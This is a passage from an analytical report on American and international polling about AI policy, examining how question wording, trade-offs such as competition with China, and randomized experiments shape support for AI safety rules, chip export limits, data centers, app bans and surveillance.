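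As reported, none of these questions specifies what falling behind would mean. One respondent might picture Chinese hackers shutting down American hospitals, while another might picture lower profits at a few technology companies. A question that included the words "even if China's armed forces end up with better AI than ours" would test the effect of national security concerns much more directly, and might well reduce the majority for caution. So far, explicit security language has mostly appeared on the cautious side of the questions, as in the AI Policy Institute's reference to terrorists and Fox's "risks to the U.S."

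What people hear just before a question also affects their answers. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative pollster, asked the same people twice about the pace of AI development. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% preferred policies that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible, up 14 points from the first time. That is a large shift for one survey, though two-thirds still didn't choose speed. Some of the increase may come from respondents who guessed which answer the pollster wanted. The project had no comparison group that answered twice without the material on China, so randomized experiments are better evidence of how such messages affect opinion.

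### Whether people accept the trade-off

CBS's two findings contradict each other only if slowing down means losing the lead. American AI development could be slower than it is today and still faster than China's. If American AI were improving at 100 units a year and Chinese AI at 70, cutting the American rate to 85 would satisfy both wishes.

Carol, the van driver from Ohio, could give both answers. When asked whether AI development should slow down, she thinks of self-driving trucks and says yes. When asked whether the United States should develop AI faster than China, she also says yes, because she doesn't want China to be ahead. If an interviewer insisted that she could have only one, she might not believe it.

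Change Research found a similar combination of views in March 2025, with majorities supporting stricter rules at home, keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. These views can be consistent, because a country that tightens its own rules could still stay ahead by slowing its rival, though that might not work.

People may also doubt that the United States has a lead to lose. Only 12% of Americans in Pew's June survey put their country ahead of China. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026) shows that even among Republicans and people who lean Republican, only 17% put the United States ahead, while 30% put China ahead. People who think China is already winning would not see "even if it means losing the lead" as a sacrifice.

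But this belief seems to depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Futurism reports that in a global poll by the British firm Public First, 51% of Americans said their country was leading in AI, 24% said China was, and 25% didn't know. Pew let people answer that the two countries were equally advanced, but only 18% did, too few to account for the 39-point gap between the two polls. Many people probably have no settled view of who is ahead and form one based on the wording.

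Another premise of the trade-off is that AI makes the country more competitive. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found in April 2026 that 38% of registered voters thought AI helped US competitiveness with other countries, 32% thought it hurt, and 29% thought it made no difference. About six in ten didn't accept the premise, and they have an obvious reason to choose safety when a pollster sets it against the race. The majorities for caution are real, but they include an unknown number of people who don't expect caution to make the country less competitive.

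### Party differences

Republicans and Democrats largely agree about hacking, the AI danger closest to ordinary national security. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the autumn of 2026, 73% of Americans, including majorities across partisan groups, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The parties disagreed more about other dangers. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, and the gap was wider on economic inequality, at 66% to 36%.

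Democrats and Republicans differ little on what to do about AI when poll questions don't mention China. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

The parties also divide over the race itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters stood out for wanting to keep the lead. Republicans were also more willing than Democrats to forge ahead in the Fox poll, although majorities of every group in that poll urged caution. The parties seem to disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how much the race should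 limit what the government does about it, although economic inequality and extinction are clear exceptions.

Another result from the AP-NORC poll suggests that the disagreement may be spreading. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. That gap of roughly 25 points is much larger than the 5 points YouGov found, though different methods could account for some of the difference. Some Republicans may also be following Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would benefit. If so, the effect is uneven, because CBS found in the same month that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship.

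The equal 75% shares from 2024 are a poor baseline for measuring such a trend because the AI Policy Institute's question gave Republicans a national security reason to choose caution, while the later questions mostly gave them one to choose speed.

### Proposals that vary at random

People may support "stricter regulation" in a poll because they want to be safe, distrust technology companies, or generally like government action. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) separated these reasons with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

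Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in three features:

- the aim, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- the authors, who were either government authorities or technology firms
- the level, which was either national or international

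Before each set of three, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They then chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They preferred governments over firms, and international over national rules, by only 3 points each. Because every pair has one winner, the average proposal wins 50% of the time, so a 12-point gap means safety proposals won about 56% of their comparisons and innovation proposals about 44%.

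Those figures understate how often people sided with safety when they had to choose. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so a safety proposal could do no better than 50% on average. In the other 57%, the share won by the safety proposal must have been about

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.50) ÷ 0.57 = 0.61.

That is a solid majority, but lower than the 73% to 80% in the simpler American polls. One reason may be that "technological innovation" is an attractive alternative, and neither option included a flattering word like "careful". People also had two other features to weigh. Inattention probably contributed little, since the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the 39% of respondents who did not pass a demanding attention check.

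Adding up the rounded effects of the three features gives a predicted success rate for any combination:

| Aim | Authors | Level | Predicted share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Governments | International | 59% |
| Safety | Technology firms | National | 53% |
| Innovation | Governments | International | 47% |
| Innovation | Technology firms | National | 41% |

A safety proposal written by technology firms for one country gets more support than an innovation proposal that governments write together, so the preference for safety is not just a liking for government or a distrust of companies. A single poll question can't show this, because every respondent judges the same combination of goal, author and scope.

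The preference for safety was about as strong for warfare as for the other two areas, even though the introductory text on warfare mentioned battlefield advantage. Respondents also favored international rules more strongly for warfare. One would expect the reverse if most of them had thought of military AI as a race to win.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis (p = 0.072). Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This matters for any plan to avoid the trade-off by having both countries slow down together, because international rules have the least appeal in the two countries that would have to agree to them.

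People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while people on the political left and right had similar preferences. This is consistent with the American party gap, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and party loyalty in the United States involves much more than that.

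None of the proposals in the experiment mentioned China or national leadership. The results therefore show that people put safety ahead of innovation, but not that they would accept second place in the race for the sake of safety. Researchers could add a fourth feature giving the country's position relative to its main rival in five years, such as two years ahead, level or two years behind. They could then estimate how much of a lead people would give up for safer AI.

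### Whether the polls amount to a mandate

The best argument for treating these polls as a mandate for regulation is that sponsors with different interests get similar results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), whose campaigning could be a reason to discount its results, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project exists to promote American technological competitiveness, yet its survey with Gallup had one of the widest margins, 80% to 9%. Fox's polls had similar results. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

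A politician who says the public wants to race ahead without rules therefore has very little evidence to cite. In the four polls compared above with exact shares, no more than 23% of respondents chose the faster option.

One argument against reading these polls as a mandate is that the answers specify little. In Fox's poll, 80% of voters favored a careful approach, but when asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A voter who wants companies to police themselves may be among that 80%, but is unlikely to support a new federal regulator.

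Voters may also not care enough to act on these views. When Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody says technology. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety first, but more of them thought Trump prioritized innovation (42%) than safety (28%). Still, 40% of them approved of his AI policy and 18% disapproved, with the rest unsure.

Sponsors' interests are another reason for caution, especially with a single striking number. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* says that the organization was founded to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that its mission includes pressuring lawmakers to act. That doesn't make its figures false, but it is a reason to check which answers the poll offered. The poll asked about an AI model that could both protect computers from cyberattacks and launch them. Respondents could say that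 nobody should ever develop it (34%), that development should be slow, careful and regulated (58%), or that private companies should develop it freely (8%). No option fit people who wanted quick development with firm rules, though the second was probably the closest.

Support is lower under other question designs. Earlier polling by the institute found 82% for slowing AI down and 8% for speeding it up, after asking respondents about catastrophic accidents. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* describes a January 2024 survey that gave an argument for each side and let people choose neither. A plurality of 47% favored slowing down, while 24% favored speeding up and 29% were in the middle.

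Advocates of rapid AI development make similar choices. America's New Majority Project announced that the Chinese threat "changes opinion" on rapid development. Opinion did shift by 14 points, but most respondents still did not choose the fastest option.

The polls suggest that a member of Congress could vote for safety rules without angering most voters, but they are poor evidence of how those voters would react if the United States then fell visibly behind China. RAND found that 72% of respondents thought American leadership in AI was important, and many people who chose safety in these polls presumably expected the United States to keep its lead.

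## Polls on chip exports, data centers, app bans and surveillance

People can easily agree that safety or national leadership matters when a poll question mentions no drawbacks. Four narrower policies have more definite drawbacks. Limits on chip exports reduce American companies' sales, data centers use a community's electricity and water, a TikTok ban takes away an app that many people enjoy, and surveillance reduces privacy. Americans mostly accept the security argument for chip limits, mostly reject it for data centers, and are more divided on a TikTok ban and surveillance.

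### Selling chips to China

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,023 likely voters which goal should have priority for advanced AI chips. According to AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), 64% chose "restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", and 25% chose helping American companies sell more technology and compete in global markets. Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%) chose restricting sales at similar rates.

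The words "when needed" make the first option hard to reject because they imply the restriction would protect the country. Voters had also just answered questions about three bills to tighten export controls, each of which had at least 60% support. AIPI (2026) concluded that voters understand advanced chips "primarily as a national security concern". That may be true, but the question included the security reason, so the answers don't show whether voters would have thought of it themselves.

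American Compass (2026), a think tank that wants a complete ban on these sales, commissioned a more detailed question. In early May 2026, YouGov told 1,000 registered voters that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips, then gave them an argument for each side. The argument for selling was that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, giving the United States a strategic advantage. The argument against was that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market. A second question offered a compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. After both questions, 58% wanted no sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the best ones.

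Both polls mentioned lost business, but neither made it look very costly. American Compass even gave a reason to think the Chinese market was out of reach. Neither question mentioned jobs. People in a town with a chip factory, such as Newport in Wales, might answer differently if told that a ban would close the factory.

American Compass also asked voters who favored at least some restrictions to choose the best argument for them. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime such as the Chinese Communist Party. Another 17% chose the need to build the biggest possible lead in the AI race, 18% chose the argument that China steals technology from American companies and then pushes them out, and 21% found none of the arguments good. Few surveys separate the security argument from the race argument. The security argument was more popular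 in this one, although some people may have chosen it because they dislike the Chinese government.

Support for restrictions depends heavily on who would pay. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans would prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. But only 34% favored significantly reducing trade with China even if this led to greater costs for American consumers, down from 57% in 2021. Higher prices can't explain the whole gap, since a general cut in trade would also affect goods few people consider dangerous, such as toys and soybeans.

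Some of the support for limits on technology is also shallow. In April 2025, Verasight asked 1,000 adults about policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies such as AI. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports that 40% approved, 17% disapproved, and 44% chose the option of neither approving nor disapproving. Few people oppose the limits in any of these polls, but many may not have a firm view until a pollster asks for one.

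### Data centers and the China argument

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. The Trump administration has repeatedly argued that the United States needs more of them to get ahead of adversaries such as China. Officials have described winning the AI race as a matter of national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*.

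The public has quickly turned against data centers. Voter support for building them across the United States fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026 (Change Research, 2026). Local opposition rose by 12 percentage points between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, even though people's expectations of AI barely changed (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*). In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant there (Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

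Gallup then asked people for their reasons in an open question. Half of those who opposed a data center nearby mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five opponents mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs. Gallup's account of the answers includes no mention of China or national security from either side.

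Several polls have set the China argument against these local concerns. In a June 2026 poll for the news service The Center Square, *Data center opposition more important than competition with China*, 2,585 registered voters were asked whether building more data centers was important for national security and competing with China, or not worth the potential strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. In an August poll for the same service, reported by the Illinois Radio Network, the argument for building was economic growth and the country's technology future, and the alternative was letting communities limit data centers that strain local resources.

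The Rainey Center, a think tank that favors building data centers, has asked voters the same question twice. It told them that if the United States doesn't build enough data centers, companies may build them in other countries, including China. Voters then chose between making it easier to build at home, "even if it increases local electricity demand", and putting local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas. The results are in the center's *Data Centers* reports from March and May 2026.

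| Poll | Argument for building | Chose building | Chose local concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey Center, February 2026 | Otherwise companies may build overseas, including in China | 32% | About 42% |
| Rainey Center, May 2026 | Same | 28% | 48% |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | National security and competing with China | 29% | 54% |
| Illinois Radio Network, August 2026 | Economic growth and the country's technology future | 22% | 68% |

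More respondents chose local concerns every time, and the China argument did not do much better than the growth argument. The comparison with the August poll is rough, because letting a community set limits is a milder position than saying that data centers aren't worth the strain. The June options also aren't opposites, since someone could believe that data centers are important for national security and still not want the strain.

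Less than a third of voters favored building data centers at home when the Rainey Center asked, even though the only downside its question mentioned was higher demand for electricity, not higher bills. Its March report still claimed that support "crystallizes" when people see data centers as part of a competition with China. That claim is closer to the truth for Republicans, 43% of whom chose building at home in February, but in May they were evenly split, at 39% for each option.

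The center also tested the China argument against other arguments for data centers. In May, it read voters eight arguments and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. "More likely" had its largest lead, 37 points, for the argument that critics had spread lies and that new centers bring their own power and recycle water. The lead was 36 points for lower property taxes, 35 for blue-collar jobs and 30 for beating China in the AI arms race. It was smallest, at 24 points, for a warning that family photos and passwords would end up in Chinese data centers.

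These scores can't show how many minds an argument changed, because people who already support data centers will probably say that any favorable argument makes them more supportive. Head-to-head comparisons avoid that problem. In July, the Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) had 1,017 voters choose between pairs of arguments. Jobs won 65% of its pairings, the AI arms race 40%, and Chinese data storage 39%. The China arguments were therefore less persuasive than the 50% average, though they didn't necessarily put people off.

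In a March 2026 survey of 3,417 people in 13 states, 58% said that US competitiveness in AI was extremely or very important. But when asked how they would react to learning that a local data center supported AI, 26% said they would become more supportive, 25% said less supportive, and 43% said it would make no difference. *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026), a report on the survey by the research firm Escalent, attributes this to people not wanting data centers near their homes.

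The cleanest test of whether a security argument changes support for data centers would be to present it to a random half of a poll's sample, and none of these American polls did that. A German experiment came closer. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025) found that prompting people to think about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own computing and data, only marginally raised support for building more data centers. Sovereignty is a broader idea than security, but the result suggests that the China argument would also have a small effect.

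Electricity prices may matter less to support for data centers than the polls make it seem. In a November 2025 poll of 1,000 people, about two-thirds thought a data center would raise local electricity prices, but concerns about the community's quality of life were twice as important as prices in explaining support (Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026)). E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that many people in a Politico poll would support a local center even if it raised their bills a little. The Trump administration has had large tech companies pledge to secure their own power, but much of the opposition will probably remain even if that keeps local bills down.

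In June 2026, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer in its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. People imagining a negotiation with a tech company have a reason to ask for more than they would accept, so the amounts are probably too high. But the method could measure the value of a security argument. For example, the institute could tell half of its respondents that the center would serve the armed forces. If their median answer was $8,000 and the other half's was $10,000, the argument would be worth about $2,000 a person.

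One security concern, foreign access to Americans' personal data, competes with local concerns about data centers. When the Rainey Center asked voters in May to rank seven priorities for data centers, 22% put protecting local land, water and natural resources first, 21% put protecting Americans' personal data from foreign access first, and 20% put keeping local electricity prices low first. Only 10% put beating China in the AI race first, and 36% put it last.

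### Banning TikTok, and whose data is at risk

Support for banning TikTok fell from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025. McClain (2025), in *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban*, an analysis of Pew surveys, reports that 32% opposed a ban in early 2025 and 33% were unsure. Support had already fallen to 32% by the summer of 2024. Congress had by then passed the law that threatened TikTok with a ban, which made losing the app a realistic prospect, but the surveys can't show whether this changed people's minds.

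The share of adults who called TikTok a threat to national security also fell, from 59% in May 2023 to 49% in 2025. The decline was steepest among Republicans, from 70% to 54%. The share of all adults who called it a major threat fell from 29% to 21%. Even in 2025, more adults saw a threat than supported a ban, so at least 15% must have seen a threat without supporting a ban.

Pew asked supporters and opponents of a TikTok ban for their reasons. Among supporters, 83% said the risk to users' data security was a major reason, and 75% said the same of the app's Chinese ownership. Among opponents, 74% gave free speech as a major reason, 63% said that TikTok provides information and entertainment, and 61% thought there wasn't enough evidence of a threat.

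Poll respondents who choose "data security" as their reason for supporting an app ban can be worried about their family's privacy or about the country's security. A parent might choose it because her son's videos and messages are on a Chinese company's servers, while a retired army officer might choose it because the app could reveal where soldiers are.

Pew's results for people who don't use TikTok help to separate the two. Among supporters of a ban, 85% of non-users gave users' data security as a major reason, compared with 70% of users. The non-users were also more likely to cite Chinese ownership, by 77% to 56%. They have no account of their own to protect, so much of the support for a ban seems to come from people who are worried about others or about the country. Some of them may be thinking of their children, which is closer to Carol's fear than to the officer's.

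The Rainey Center has asked about both fears, but its questions don't separate them. In its *Domestic Energy and Data Centers*, 77% of voters called American data held in Chinese data centers an extremely or very important national security threat. In its December 2025 survey, 74% said it was extremely or very important that Americans' personal data not be held there. The figures are so close that many people probably didn't consider the two questions separately. Again, fewer people supported a measure than agreed with the concern behind it. In May 2026, 66% said that keeping personal data out of China and other adversary countries was extremely or very important, but only 48% supported banning its storage in Chinese data centers, and 36% opposed a ban. That opposition is surprisingly high for a ban with no stated cost, and some people may have misread the question.

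DeepSeek's chatbot raises the same two fears, since it is also Chinese and people type private matters into it. But the TikTok figures are a poor guide to opinion on banning it. A DeepSeek ban should be easier to accept, because many of the reasons for keeping TikTok apply less to a chatbot that has close American substitutes and isn't where people go to find an audience. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without sending data to China. A poll that asked separately about banning the app and banning the downloaded model would help distinguish fear for one's data from fear of Chinese technology itself.

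### Surveillance as a trade-off

Polls on surveillance often ask people to choose between security and liberty. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, a well-known question asked Americans whether it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, or whether the country should preserve its freedoms even at some risk. Critics object that the question assumes people face a trade-off when it should test whether they do. A person faces one only if they believe both that a measure works and that it harms privacy.

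Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020), in *Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*, use a telephone survey of 1,036 Americans from the summer of 2007. The survey covered five measures: reading ordinary people's emails, collecting the phone numbers they dial, listening to their calls, making them carry a national identity card, and scanning airline passengers with x-ray machines. For each measure, it asked separately whether the measure would be effective in reducing the threat of terrorism and whether it violated "the personal privacy of people like you", so there were four possible views of each.

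| | Doesn't violate privacy | Violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | Over a third, on average | Less than one in five |
| **Not effective** | About 11% | Over a third |

Only people in the top right cell, who thought a measure worked but harmed privacy, faced a trade-off. They made up between 6% and 26% of the sample, depending on the measure. Most people had an easy choice, because they thought either that a measure worked and didn't harm privacy, or that it harmed privacy and didn't work. If a pollster made them choose between security and liberty, the first group would seem willing to give up privacy, even though they didn't think they were losing any.

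Earlier European research had similar results. Several large studies summarized by Krueger and colleagues, including a project called PRISMS, found that the trade-off doesn't explain how most Europeans think about security and privacy. Europeans don't generally believe that protecting privacy makes them less safe. Some critics also object on moral grounds that presenting the two as competing makes privacy look like a luxury, since few people will put it above staying alive.

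The American figures probably exaggerate how rare the trade-off is. The questions allowed only yes or no, and "violate" is a strong word. Someone who finds airport scanners a bit intrusive but worth it might say that they don't violate their privacy, despite having accepted a trade-off. People may also adjust their beliefs to suit a decision they have already made, which is more comfortable than admitting its drawbacks. The survey also dates from 2007, long before AI could read millions of emails.

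The two beliefs still help to explain support. Krueger and colleagues found that people who felt more threatened by terrorism were more supportive of these measures only if they thought the measures worked. The same may hold for data centers, since someone can be very worried about China and not believe that building data centers would help.

A newer experiment could show whether people's priorities change when they have to face a trade-off. An and Zhu registered it in March 2026 as *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (2026). It concerns AI systems that manage road traffic, so "safety" here means fewer accidents and has nothing to do with foreign enemies. The plan has three steps:

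1. All 2,000 participants rate the importance of traffic efficiency, traffic safety and the privacy of personal data from 1 to 9.
2. A random 1,800 of them choose between two traffic systems, twice. The systems vary in how much they improve traffic flow, how safe they are and what data they collect. The other 200 read a neutral description of AI traffic management.
3. Everyone rates the three goals again.

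The group of 200 serves as a comparison because people may change their ratings just from thinking about the subject for longer. If the importance rating for privacy fell by 0.6 points among people who made the choices and by 0.2 among those who didn't, the effect of facing the trade-off would be the difference, 0.4 points.

With only 200 people in the second group, the experiment could miss a small effect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the groups must exceed

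1.96 × √(2² ÷ 1,800 + 2² ÷ 200) = 0.29 points

to be statistically significant. Two groups of 1,000 would lower this to about 0.18. An and Zhu's design gives more people the choices because it also has to compare many combinations of features.

The registration lists an end date of December 31, 2026 and no results. If people rate privacy as less important after choosing an intrusive system, that would suggest they are justifying their choice, while a higher rating would suggest they hadn't appreciated privacy until they saw what they might lose. If either change occurred with national security in place of road safety, ordinary polls would be measuring priorities that people might revise once they faced a real decision.

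### Whether it matters who pays

The simplest explanation for the differences in support for these policies is that people favor security measures when the burden falls on someone else. Chip companies would bear most of the cost of an export ban, while a data center affects the people who live near it. In a 2025 poll, 45% of people who didn't use TikTok supported banning it, compared with 12% of users.

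Fear of losing an account can't be the whole explanation, because most non-users didn't support a ban either. Far more people would stop chip sales than ban the app. Free speech may account for some of the difference, since people can object to a ban on principle without using the app, while few people think of Nvidia's exports as speech.

Attitudes to the AI industry could also produce this pattern. Export bans hurt large technology companies and new data centers help them, so people who distrust those companies have a reason to support the bans and oppose the data centers even if they never consider China. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. Its results suggest that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a proposed data center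 by their view of the AI industry as a whole.

Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the same export ban to everyone and randomly varying its stated economic effect. Some respondents would read that the ban lowers a chip company's profits, others that it closes a factory in their state, and others that it makes their next phone $100 more expensive. If support fell only in the last two groups, that would be good evidence that people support a ban more readily when the economic harm falls on others.

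There is some evidence that security can matter to people who would pay for it themselves. In Heering and Voeten's German study, geopolitics did little to persuade people that they needed more data centers. But in the second part of the study, people judged data centers whose features varied at random, including the operator's nationality, the energy source and the effect on electricity prices. They strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this preference was large even compared with the effect of a substantial rise in electricity prices.

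## Experiments on whether security messages change opinion

A large American experiment in 2018 found that short messages about an AI arms race with China did little to change people's views. Descriptions of particular weapons have had bigger effects, especially when people learned that a rival was developing the weapons or that the weapons would protect American soldiers. Several newer tests only compare messages with one another, so they show which messages people find more persuasive but not whether the messages changed anyone's opinion.

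### What random assignment adds

Some pollsters ask the same people a question twice, as the Reagan Institute did before and after mentioning a strategic advantage over China. This design can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of being asked again.

Ideally, a researcher would compare what Carol, the van driver from Ohio, says after hearing about China with what she would have said at that moment if she hadn't. Nobody can observe both. Researchers get around this by dividing a large sample at random. Chance decides who reads the message, so the groups should be alike on average in age, party, feelings about China and everything else. The estimated effect is then

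effect = average answer of people who read the message − average answer of people who didn't.

Without random assignment, researchers have to infer causes from correlations, as RAND did when it linked support for American leadership in AI to familiarity with the technology. RAND would have had much better evidence of a cause if it had given a random half of its sample an article about AI's economic promise and found a difference in support between the halves.

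For the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters judged quotes about AI from prominent people. The names were removed and the order was randomized so that no speaker benefited from fame or from always coming first. But voters weren't randomly assigned to see the quotes or not, so the survey can't show what they would have thought without them. In the same survey, 36% chose "a big threat" as closest to how they see AI, and 35% chose "concerning".

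Participants in these experiments usually answer within minutes of reading a message, and the effect may fade within hours. They also seldom hear the other side, whereas a politician who warns about China on television will probably face an opponent who warns about jobs. Experiments are therefore better for showing that a message can change opinion than for predicting the effect of a real campaign. There are also few experiments to draw on. Only 12.4% of the studies that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers used them.

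### Prominence, belief and preference

A security message can have at least three effects, and each needs a separate survey question to measure it. Suppose Carol reads an article about foreign hackers who use AI to shut down hospitals.

An article about AI and security might make security more prominent in a reader's mind. She might then mention hackers before self-driving trucks when asked what worries her about AI, even though her estimate of the chance of an attack hasn't risen. To detect this, a researcher needs to ask an open-ended question after she reads the article.

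A security message might also change a respondent's beliefs. If she put the chance of a serious attack within ten years at 30% before the message and 50% after, she has learned something or at least been alarmed. A survey question about likelihood would detect the change.

Finally, a security message might change Carol's views on policy, such as whether to ban chip sales to China. Greater fear doesn't necessarily change those views, as the 2007 survey on surveillance showed. Carol could be terrified of hackers and still doubt that a chip ban would stop them.

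In a seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. This is consistent with beliefs about danger influencing policy preferences. But they measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so something else, such as general caution, could explain both the perceived risk and the support for regulation.

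### The 2018 arms-race experiment

The June 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans assessed 13 AI problems also included an experiment on the race with China, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command.

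A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others read one of three additional texts:

- The nationalist text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, particularly for military use. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb.
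- The war-risk text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they couldn't understand or control, and that accidents could escalate quickly and involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning in the same words, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and also thought that well-managed AI could benefit the whole world.

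Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The suggested forms of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards.

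| Additional text | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The nationalist text didn't increase support for military AI. Only the war-risk text had a clear effect. It reduced support, with agreement falling by 3 percentage points and disagreement rising by 6.

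Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27% decrease in agreement, which is probably a relative decrease, though it is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. They scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". Among people who gave an opinion, the average was roughly 30% lower in the war-risk group (0.43) than in the control group (about 0.62). The report's summary describes the effect better, saying that information about the risks "slightly decreases" support.

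Even this effect is uncertain. With three texts and two statements, the experiment made six comparisons with the control group. If none of the texts had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26, or about one in four.

A rough calculation from the published tables gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the war-risk effect, which is above the threshold of about 0.008 (0.05 ÷ 6) set by the usual correction for six tests. Oddly, the common-humanity text had no effect, even though it contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation. Musk's mention of a world war may have mattered, or the hopeful end of Hawking's quote may have offset the warning, but chance is a simpler explanation than either.

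The null results are just as uncertain. Before weighting, with about 500 people in each group, a difference in agreement has to exceed roughly 6 points to be statistically significant. The nationalist text may have lowered support for military investment by as much as 8 points or raised it by as much as 4 or 5. Each group would need about 2,100 people for an observed difference of 3 points to be significant.

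### Why the nationalist message may have failed

The control group had already read that China and the United States were in an arms race. The experiment therefore tested the effect of telling people more about the race, and didn't compare the race frame with no frame. A control group that read only a neutral definition of AI might have been less keen on military investment.

Many people also already thought China was strong in AI, so they would have learned little from a leaked memo about its progress. In another experiment in the same survey, a random half of respondents rated AI research in the United States and the other half rated AI research in China. Of those asked about China, 53% rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States.

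Respondents also treated the two statements as compatible. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, and it would have been strongly negative if people had seen investment and cooperation as alternatives. Many evidently felt that their country could build better military AI while negotiating with China about safety, just as many in later polls wanted AI to slow down and America to stay ahead.

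In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's online chapter on these results, Zhang and Dafoe conclude that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". Someone who fears a war caused by AI won't turn against military investment without some reason to think such investment makes cooperation less likely. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing op-eds or videos that make this link. Op-eds are a sensible choice, since the political scientist Alexander Coppock and colleagues have found that such articles can have long-lasting effects on opinion.

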